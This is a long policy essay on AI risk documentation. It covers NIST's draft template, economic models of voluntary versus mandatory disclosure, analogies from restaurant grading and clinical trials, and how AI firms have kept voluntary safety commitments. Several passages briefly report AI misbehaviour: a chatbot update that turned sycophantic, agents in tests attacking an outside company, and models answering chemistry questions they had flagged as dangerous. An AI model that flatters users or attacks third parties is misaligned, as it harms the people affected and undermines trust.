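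A developer that took the recommendations seriously would publish most of what parents need. Three of the fields apply because of what the developer itself knows or has experienced, whether or not the harm is public, so the draft does expect something of a company that makes a private discovery.

But describing a limitation is different from explaining the risk it creates. A parent might read "Wren sometimes mistakes pounds for kilograms" as a minor fault in arithmetic and not realise that it could lead to an overdose. The developer would explain who could be hurt and how badly in the risk field, but the profile may not recommend filling it in.

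That depends on whether the public record must concern the same kind of harm. If it must, the condition excludes Wren's dosing errors, because nobody has reported any. If any documented harm from a similar model is enough, the condition covers almost every general-purpose chatbot. Wren's developer could hardly claim that chatbots like its own had no record of harm after OpenAI published its account of its April 2025 update.

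The second reading fits the draft's wording better, because the draft refers to "negative impacts" in general. But the draft does not say what counts as a similar model, and developers could dispute whether a harm has been "traced" to a model. For instance, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, so another developer could say that nobody had yet traced that harm to a model.

Evidence of danger might also not count as an "impact". With CAISI, the company Scale AI built DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop reports that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. That finding belongs in a risk analysis, but it records how models behaved in a test rather than an injury.

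A developer that never ran the dosing test would have even less to disclose under the draft, because it would know of no limitation to report and AI 300-1 does not require any testing. OSHA's rule for chemicals does not require testing either, but under that rule companies must disclose the hazards they know about.

### Models without their guardrails

The template does not cover Wren's filter, which checks the model's answers, because the filter is part of the larger AI system rather than the model. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

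The error rate on questions like those in the test is 1% for people who use the developer's app and 6% for customers of a company that licensed the model without the filter. Wren's developer could mention the filter in the risk field, which has room for measures taken against a risk. But there is no field for the results with the filter on, and it is unclear which of the two figures is the "residual risk" in a document about the model alone.

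NIST originally considered covering whole systems, but in its *Extended Outline*, published in September 2025, it proposed covering only datasets and models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, objected that many of the most important risks arise from how a system's parts interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST to say it would return to the subject.

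The July draft meets part of this request by leaving systems to "future work". Amironesei and Dunietz still say there is too little literature to base a standard on. They also say NIST has found no principled way to include some components around a model while excluding others, and they invite suggestions.

NIST's position is reasonable if the aim is to describe every component of a complicated product. A chatbot may use a search engine, a memory of past conversations and several filters, and companies combine these parts in different ways. CDT is right about the risks, but the field can have several frameworks without having agreed on one.

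The argument is less convincing when the only fact to document is whether the safeguards were on during a test. OpenAI and Anthropic already state this for some results in their system cards. NIST could require it for every published result without deciding which components belong to a model, and readers could then see that Wren's 6% and 1% are results for different products.

NIST is also developing a way to test whole systems. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to their own systems and goals. Its comment period ended on 6 October. If companies adopt the method, they will have more evidence about complete products, and it will be harder to argue that documentation should cover only the model.

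### Why the risk field is optional

AI 300-1 has to suit very different organisations. A small laboratory that releases a program for sorting photographs of flowers could reasonably object to writing the risk analysis expected for ChatGPT. Documentation takes time and money and can slow the release of frequent updates. Amironesei and Dunietz also warn that a long document can overwhelm the public and is harder to keep up to date.

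Detailed documentation could also reveal trade secrets, help attackers, or expose personal information in the training data. The draft tells developers to weigh these risks against readers' needs, with the expectation that different developers will reach different conclusions.

These are good reasons not to prescribe the length or detail of a risk analysis, but they do not justify letting a developer that knows of a serious harm leave the field empty. An empty field could mean that the developer found no risks, did not look, or preferred not to say. A company choosing between two chatbots needs to know which, and if most developers leave the field empty, no single omission will look suspicious.

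The condition about public harm makes this worse, because it puts the least pressure on a developer who discovers a problem the public doesn't know about. By the time the profile clearly recommends a risk analysis, journalists or researchers may already have reported the problem.

One practical argument for the condition is that an outsider can check whether anyone has published reports of harm but cannot easily check what a developer knows. A requirement that depended on private knowledge might also reward a company for keeping no records.

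However, NIST accepts this difficulty elsewhere in the draft. The default profile requires a dataset provider to say so if it knows the data include personal information. Its recommendations about limitations also depend on what the developer knows. The profile could treat known risks of serious harm in the same way. A false claim of conformity would still matter if the company's records were later revealed.

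The draft also contains a simple solution for empty fields. A provider may write that some facts about a dataset, such as its collection date, are unknown, or that nobody labelled the data by hand. The risk field could similarly require one of a few short answers: no serious risk found, not tested, or details withheld, with a reason. The flower program's developer could answer in a minute, and a company with a dangerous test result could keep the details from attackers while disclosing that it had withheld them.

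A stricter rule could lead developers to follow only the base template or ignore the standard, and readers would then lose whatever the flexible version might have persuaded developers to publish. NIST says that support for a common format comes most notably from industry, which hopes the format will make documents easier to write and use. Some of that support could disappear if the format required embarrassing disclosures. Nobody can yet say how much, because developers have not had a finished version to accept or reject.

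The draft lets other organisations demand more. Anybody can write a profile for a particular industry, level of risk or place, and a profile can make an optional part required but cannot relax the base template. A group of hospitals could write one that required a risk analysis from every chatbot developer that wanted their business. An organisation that certifies conformity could also insist on fields that the profile only recommends. Either approach would set a clear expectation, but only for developers that wanted the hospitals' business or the certificate.

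The draft's advice on preparing documents may prove as useful as the template. It recommends that developers start writing while they are still designing a model, have the people who did each piece of work describe it, and keep records from important stages. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that staff often behave differently when they expect outsiders to see their decisions. If Wren's developer followed the draft's advice, it would have the kind of dated record that is missing in *Raine*, even if it never published that record.

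### From draft to international standard

AI 300-1 is one of two documents in NIST's Zero Drafts project, which began in March 2025. The other will be a general framework for testing AI. Standards organisations work by consensus, which can be slow, and they often hear from a narrow range of experts. NIST hopes to help with both problems by collecting comments widely and giving these organisations a nearly complete proposal.

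Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, took part at an early stage. Its *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* asked for plain language, sample documents, and trials with businesses outside the technology industry. It warned that developers might otherwise technically disclose information that few people could interpret. The July draft recommends plain language and invites organisations to try out the templates, but it contains no completed examples. Amironesei and Dunietz asked reviewers whether to add some. A completed risk field would be particularly helpful because it would show developers how much detail NIST wants.

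Comments on the July draft closed on 16 September 2026, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST has said the next revision may be the final one. No revision appears to have come out by early December.

NIST will submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If the committee approves, it will propose the text as a new project to SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). If SC 42 accepts the project, its members will negotiate the wording under their usual rules.

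NIST expects to contribute heavily to those negotiations, but it will be one participant among many and does not plan to maintain its own version afterwards. The international committee could therefore require the risk field, leave it as it is or remove it.

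## When firms disclose risks without being forced

NIST's template lets developers skip the section on risks. According to an influential argument in economics, this freedom does little harm because customers will think the worst of a firm that says nothing, so nearly every firm will disclose. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) present versions of this argument. If the argument applies to AI, legislators need only forbid developers to lie.

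### Why silence unravels

Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see from its size that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller anticipates this and writes the true number.

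The same reasoning applies to a dangerous product. Suppose a product is worth 100 to every buyer before counting the harm it may do them. A third of firms make a version with an expected harm of 10, a third make one with 50, and a third make one with 90. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it. Buyers know these proportions but not which version a given firm makes. Each firm charges the most that buyers will pay.

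If every firm stays silent, buyers expect a harm of 50 and pay 50. The safest firms can do better by proving that their harm is 10 and charging 90, so they disclose. Buyers then infer that a silent firm's harm is either 50 or 90, an average of 70, and pay only 30. A firm with a harm of 50 would get 50 by disclosing, so it discloses too. Only the most dangerous firms are still silent, so buyers infer a harm of 90 and pay them 10, the same price they would get by disclosing.

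Economists call this process unravelling. It only requires buyers to think about why a seller might keep quiet. Milgrom describes their attitude as "extreme skepticism". The process does not depend on competition, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist, or on buyers having dealt with the seller before.

Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, people are better off without a law that requires it. A broad duty, such as the one in American securities law to disclose every material fact, encourages sellers to publish a lot of irrelevant material in case a buyer later sues, which makes the important facts harder to find. But he knew the result fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat his policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

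### Firms that have not tested

In the example, every firm knows how dangerous its product is. Suppose instead that half the firms have never tested, and that buyers cannot tell an untested firm from one hiding a bad result. The untested firms have nothing to disclose, and their products have an average harm of 50.

Among the firms that have tested, those with a harm of 10 or 50 still disclose. The silent group then consists of the untested firms, which are half of the market, and the most dangerous firms, which are a sixth of it. Three out of four silent firms are therefore untested, and the average harm in the group is

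¾ × 50 + ¼ × 90 = 60.

Buyers pay 40 to a firm that discloses nothing. A firm that knows its harm is 90 would get only 10 if it disclosed this, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops.

Buyers pay 40 for products worth 40 on average. But those who buy from the most dangerous firms pay 40 for something worth 10, and the untested firms get 10 less than their products are worth. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe the dangerous firms as riding on the coattails of the ignorant ones.

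The more common ignorance is, the better it hides them:

| Share of firms that have not tested | What buyers pay a silent firm | What the most dangerous firm gains by silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 |
| 90% | About 49 | About 39 |

When an AI developer doesn't mention a risk, customers can't tell whether it tested and found a bad result or never tested. This is a serious problem because testing is patchy and the list of possible harms is long. When OpenAI released its April 2025 update without mentioning sycophancy, it had no test result to report. Customers would have seen the same silence from a developer that had tested for sycophancy and hidden a terrible result.

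A developer that has not tested for a risk could say so. Polinsky and Shavell assume that this statement would not be credible, because a firm with a bad result could say the same thing, and a private auditor might not find the hidden test. A government is more likely to find it because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

### Where AI differs from boxed apples

Unravelling also requires that somebody can check the claims. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A failure rate of 0.21% on a named test is like the diamond's weight, provided outsiders can repeat the test, while Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is "low" is more like the doctor's claim.

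Grossman suggests that sellers can offer a warranty when they cannot prove quality directly. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a manufacturer builds its cars, but everyone can see when a car breaks down, and the maker of a reliable car can afford to promise compensation. Buyers should then distrust a maker that offers less than full cover. Grossman was surprised that firms did not use warranties more, noting that he could not buy theft insurance from the seller of a burglar alarm. A warranty would be harder to write for a chatbot than for a car, because people can usually agree that a car has broken down but may dispute whether a chatbot caused harm. OpenAI and the Raine family, for example, disagree about whether ChatGPT caused a death.

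In Milgrom's version, a salesman has a fixed number of facts about a product, and the buyer can tell when he leaves one out. Readers of a system card are in a weaker position because they seldom know how many tests the developer ran. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts and shows that the salesman will then report the most favourable ones. The buyer protects himself by assuming that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one.

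Suspicion protects a buyer only if the buyer knows how much the seller has left out. A developer's seven best test results describe its model fairly well if it ran ten tests, but they show almost nothing if it ran 700. Readers could judge how suspicious to be if the developer also published the number of tests it ran.

Grossman concedes that a disclosure law may help when buyers do not know what to ask. He gives the example of a house, which can have so many defects that a seller cannot sensibly discuss every one. It is easier to make the seller reveal the defects he knows about. Chatbot users face the same problem. Few users in April 2025 would have thought to ask whether OpenAI's new version had begun to flatter them, so most could not have concluded anything from the company's silence.

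Other buyers know what to ask but don't consider what a firm's silence implies. If they treat a silent firm as average, they will pay it 50, and the most dangerous firm will earn 40 more by keeping quiet than by disclosing, even when every firm has tested.

Finally, unravelling requires the harm to fall on the buyer. If the same product harms only bystanders, a selfish buyer will pay 100 for it however dangerous it is, so the safest firm gains nothing by disclosing. Agents in OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in those tests. Likewise, when a criminal uses a model to harm someone, the victim is not the customer. Unravelling will not lead developers to disclose such risks, though fear of regulators or a bad reputation may.

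### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell show that a law requiring firms to disclose everything they know can backfire, because firms that must publish bad results have less reason to look for them.

In the market where half of the firms have tested, a firm that tests under voluntary disclosure has an equal chance of charging 90, 50 or 40. It charges 40 if the result is bad and it stays silent. Its average price is 60, while a firm that does not test gets 40, so testing is worth 20.

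Under a mandatory rule that the government can enforce, a firm with a bad result must admit it and charge 10. The average price after testing falls to (90 + 50 + 10) ÷ 3 = 50. An untested firm can now charge 50 rather than 40, because buyers know that a silent firm is not hiding a bad result. Testing therefore gains a firm nothing, so a firm that has to pay for its own tests will not run them and will have no results to disclose.

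The example exaggerates the effect of a disclosure duty, which reduces testing but does not necessarily end it. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing keeps some value under a mandatory rule because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. When demand is linear, testing is worth half as much to the firm as to society.

The example also leaves out buyers who change their behaviour. Even the most dangerous product is worth 10 to everyone, so if it costs nothing to make, everyone should have it whatever the test results. Testing therefore only moves money between firms and buyers, and whatever firms spend on it is wasted.

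Real customers differ in how much they value a product. Ignoring price and harm, suppose the product is worth 60 to Ana and 40 to Ben. Without a test, both expect a harm of 50, so Ana uses it and Ben does not. If a test shows the harm is 90, Ana can avoid a loss of 30. If it shows the harm is 10, Ben can gain 30 by using the product.

Voluntary disclosure helps Ben, because a firm with good news will tell him, but it does not warn Ana. A mandatory rule would help both of them, but only if the firm tests. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. Their paper therefore gives legislators a reason to worry about whether firms will test, but not a general reason to prefer voluntary disclosure.

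The danger may also be smaller for AI because, in the model, a test reveals how harmful a product is but does not help the firm make it safer. AI developers test partly to find and fix faults, as OpenAI did with its chatbot's answers to people in distress, and they would still have this reason to test under any disclosure rule. The model fits best where a fault would be embarrassing to reveal and expensive to remove. For example, if a chatbot's warmth keeps customers but makes some of them dependent, its developer might prefer not to measure the dependence.

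### Liability and a duty to test

The answer changes under strict liability, where the firm has to pay for the harm. Buyers who expect full compensation will pay 100 for any version of the product. The most dangerous firm collects 100 and pays out 90 on average whether or not it discloses, so it gains nothing by staying silent. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent in this case.

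A firm may even volunteer bad news under strict liability if its customers can use it to protect themselves. If a drug is safer with food, a manufacturer that has to compensate patients for side effects wants them to know that. Similarly, a developer that had to pay for every injury would want parents to know that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. This assumes that courts reduce or refuse compensation for people who ignore sensible precautions, since otherwise customers have less reason to be careful.

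Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms take enough care and so pay nothing. Buyers then bear the harm, as they would without liability, and firms are again discouraged from testing. The analysis covers carelessness in making a product but not the separate duty to warn, a duty that reduces what firms gain from ignorance.

It is unclear whether strict liability applies to chatbots, and no payment fully compensates for a death. Developers therefore still have some reason to hide bad results, and a disclosure duty could still discourage them from testing.

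A duty to test solves this problem directly:

| Rule | Price for an untested firm | Average price after testing | What testing gains a firm | What buyers learn about the most dangerous products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 40 | 60 | 20 | Nothing definite |
| Duty to disclose | 50 | 50 | Nothing | The truth, if anyone tests |
| Duty to test and disclose | No such firms | 50 | Firms have no choice | The truth |

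Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, but they doubt that it can. When they wrote, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not to check whether the smoke was poisonous.

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose AI model, but a law could still require developers to test for a few named harms and disclose which others they had not tested for. The required tests would stop developers from choosing not to learn about the most serious risks. The disclosures would help customers tell an untested model from a dangerous one, provided a regulator could check them against the developer's records.

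### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but restaurants had not displayed the results in their windows.

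In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, tax records of quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B on average.

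Jin and Leslie also compared voluntary with mandatory display and found that hygiene improved nearly as much when display was voluntary. Cities within the county could decide whether to require display, and some took months to do so. Inspectors issued the same cards everywhere, but restaurants in cities that had not adopted the rule could choose not to display them. In the last quarter of 1998, about 62% of the sample was under mandatory display and 34% under voluntary display, while the rest were still waiting for a card.

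This looks like unravelling, with diners assuming the worst of a restaurant that showed no card. But Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants may have been preparing for a mandatory rule, which most of the remaining cities soon adopted. The voluntary arrangement was also unusual because the county had tested every restaurant, vouched for the result and put it in a standard format. A restaurant with a bad grade therefore could not pass as untested for long. The comparison is evidence about voluntary disclosure after compulsory testing, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own tests.

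The most striking result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. It mattered because higher scores alone might have reflected more lenient inspections rather than cleaner kitchens. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) challenged this finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. With better data, they found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. The same method also showed similar "effects" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

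Their criticism does not affect the revenue result, so customers probably did use the grades, but it is much less certain that this prevented any food poisoning.

Reputation also gives restaurants a reason to be clean. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain encouraged good hygiene, but that franchisees, who run a branch under the chain's name, tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. A small company that builds an app on a famous developer's model may face a similar temptation, because the developer's name attracts some of the customers and the developer will take some of the blame.

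### Salad dressing and a laboratory game

Food labels offer a cleaner test of voluntary disclosure, since makers can measure fat cheaply and anyone can check the measurement. Until 1994, most American food companies could choose whether to print a nutrition label. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared New York supermarkets' sales of salad dressing before and after a federal law required the labels.

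Before the law required labels, every low-fat salad dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not, which fits the theory. But sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once their makers had to state the fat content, so shoppers had not been drawing the right conclusion from a missing label. Withholding the information had protected those sales, even though fat is far easier to measure than the risk that a chatbot will encourage a delusion.

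The dressing data cannot show what shoppers were thinking. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied this with a two-player game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one, much as a firm profits when customers think well of its product.

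If receivers were fully sceptical, they would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing, and every sender with a higher number would reveal it. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Jin and colleagues asked players what they expected others to do, and the senders' beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average. Senders withheld low numbers because they correctly expected receivers to overestimate them.

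Receivers did this when they lacked repeated feedback. A diner who gets ill may learn to avoid restaurants that hide their grades, but a company rarely chooses an AI model and may never find out which risks the developer left out. A VoxEU column about this research recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence". If NIST's risk field required short answers such as "not tested" or "details withheld", customers would at least notice the gap.

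### Clinical trials

Medical researchers once had much the same freedom as AI developers to decide which results to publish. But drug companies had to submit their trials to FDA, so *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) could compare the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. FDA judged 38 of the trials to be positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable.

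Doctors could not be suspicious of a missing trial because they did not know it existed. A registry addresses this by recording a trial before anyone knows the result. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials, with a deadline in September 2005. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those five months. The journals had no legal power over researchers, but researchers badly wanted to publish in them.

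Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large, US government-funded trials of heart treatments. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year the American registry opened, reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration makes researchers name their main measure in advance, so they cannot pick the most flattering one afterwards. Other things also changed over those decades, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

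Sponsors find it easier to register a trial than to report that it failed. A 2007 US law requires many trials to post their results, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. About 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Missing results were still visible, because the registry showed who owed them.

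AI developers could register their main safety tests before running them, along with the result that would count as a failure. They test too often and too informally to register every test, but they could register the ones on which they base a release decision. If a developer then didn't publish the results of a registered test, outsiders could easily see that they were missing.

### Whether anybody reads what firms must disclose

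Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure chronically fails. Lawmakers like it because it seems cheap and offends few people. But most people do not read the disclosures, many who read them do not understand them, and those who understand them often cannot use them to decide better. Each new disclosure competes for attention with all the others people receive, from mortgage papers to privacy notices. Legislators who have required a disclosure may also feel they have dealt with the problem and neglect a rule that would have worked.

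In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those looked at it too briefly to have read much. The general public is unlikely to read a 150-page system card more often.

Defenders of disclosure usually reply that a few expert readers can serve everyone else. Journalists can report the worst findings, insurers can charge more for risky products, and business customers can put pressure on a supplier. A firm may also improve a product to avoid publishing a bad figure, even if hardly anyone would have read it. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success or Failure*, Craswell (2013) distinguishes disclosures that help people choose among existing products from those that push sellers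 to make better ones.

This reply is convincing only if the experts' conclusions reach enough buyers. Suppose the most dangerous firm in the example must publish its harm of 90, while buyers who miss the news assume its product is average and pay 50. If two buyers in a thousand read the disclosure, the firm loses 0.2% of its sales. If newspapers inform 60% of buyers, it loses 60% of its sales and has a strong reason to improve. But it can still charge the other 40% the full 50, and it will not drop its price to 10 until more than 80% of buyers know the harm.

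Diners used restaurant grades partly because almost everyone who walked in saw the letter in the window. Someone has to condense a long technical document into something equally short, and that person needs the underlying figures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is therefore a strong objection to general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but a much weaker one to detailed test results written for specialists.

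Insurers may be the most useful of these specialists because only one of them has to read the disclosure carefully. If the firm has to pay for the harm it causes and insures against that cost, a single underwriter can raise the premium to reflect a harm of 90, even if no customer hears of it. This also works for harm to bystanders, which customers have little reason to care about. It does not work where courts leave victims to bear the loss, because a firm that will never have to pay doesn't need insurance.

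## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have now had several years to show what they will disclose when no law makes them. They have promised a good deal, mostly at the request of governments:

| Promise | Who took part | What companies were to publish | Who was to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | A report on each significant new model | Nobody named |
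| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | A safety framework by February 2025, and how they were following it | Nobody named |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | Any developer that sends in a report | Answers to a standard questionnaire | Nobody |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | No required report | An auditor hired by each company |

### What the companies promised

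Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to sign the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth of its eight commitments was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to cover the model's safety evaluations, its significant limitations, its effects on society and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The commitment had no deadline and applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so it did not cover a new model that only matched its rivals. Fortune (2023) noted that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

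Companies from more countries joined the Seoul commitments, including Samsung, Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework setting thresholds for severe risks, according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each also agreed to "provide public transparency" on how it was applying the framework, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company would judge what was disproportionate. Signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking their work, so a company could comply by saying that none were.

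The G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, but companies did not formally sign it as they had signed the White House commitments. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced a questionnaire for developers to report on the code, including how they identify risks and handle incidents. The OECD posts the answers without verifying them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 20 organisations in the first batch that April. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but they are mostly about procedures, so a developer can answer them all without revealing how a particular model did in a particular test.

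Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that each signatory agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team to check that they work, an external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. None of these layers requires a company to disclose the auditor's findings to the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

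The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an auditor and announce a process for internal controls by the end of the year, and their board committees "will aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announcements will be the first actions under the Accord that outsiders can check for.

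In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government reviews frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration kept the scheme's terms private and that smaller AI companies objected. In September, the advocacy group ARI published a coalition's letter asking the president to release the terms (ARI, 2026). Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

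### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. They checked whether each of the 16 signatories had published evidence before 2025 that it had kept its promises. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

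Companies did best on disclosures that also helped them sell their products. All 16 had reported their models' capabilities. OpenAI scored high overall but got no credit for reporting limitations or for saying which uses were appropriate. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

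A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because only the sixth commitment was mainly a promise to publish. A company could have protected its models from theft, as the third commitment required, and said nothing about it. The average score on the third commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, but the company scores they report fit the lower figure.) Some of the missing information was sensitive, but each question about protection from theft was answered publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more.

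A high score can also be misleading. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

Two researchers scored each answer using a detailed rubric. They initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about a quarter, which they attributed partly to the wording of the commitments. If scorers using the same rubric disagree this often about whether a company has done something, the company can usually find a reading under which it has.

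The scores also can't show whether signing changed how companies behaved. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45%, but both groups had more than a year to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

The Seoul promise is easier to judge because it called for a specific document by a deadline. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had a published framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. Sixty percent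 is a poor result for a promise that a company could keep by writing a document whose contents it largely chose. However, the 12 include most of the companies with the most capable models, and none of the 12 had published such a framework before September 2023.

### Transparency indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than a single promise, and researchers can repeat it each year. Its average score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers changed their method. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports for the index, and the companies revealed a lot of information that they had not published before. The average fell in 2025, when the questions and the group of companies changed.

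*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also gives results for companies scored in earlier editions, and these are more informative. All of these companies were scored on the same new questions, but their scores changed by very different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral did not prepare its own report for 2025, so the researchers relied on what they could find, which may explain part of its fall. That explanation does not apply to Meta, whose score halved. In a few cases, companies stopped disclosing information they had previously provided. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

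The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice more broadly. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas using public documents and survey answers. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were highest for information sharing, where the best was a B+ and no company failed. In "existential safety", which concerns the control of extremely powerful AI, the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed. The institute is not neutral on this subject. In 2023 it organised a well-known open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and a panel with a different view of the risks from extremely powerful AI might grade existential safety less harshly.

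A company's ranking depends on what the index measures. IBM holds the record for transparency, but it had not published the severe-risk framework it promised in Seoul. Anthropic ranked first for safety practice, but it was one of six companies that left the transparency researchers to collect their own evidence. Neither index can confirm that what a company publishes is true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the safety grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. A company that accurately describes weak tests may also get more credit for openness than one that runs excellent tests without publishing them.

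An annual score also gives little information about timing. A model card published two months after release counts the same in December as one published on the day of release, even though many people may have used the model before the card appeared.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

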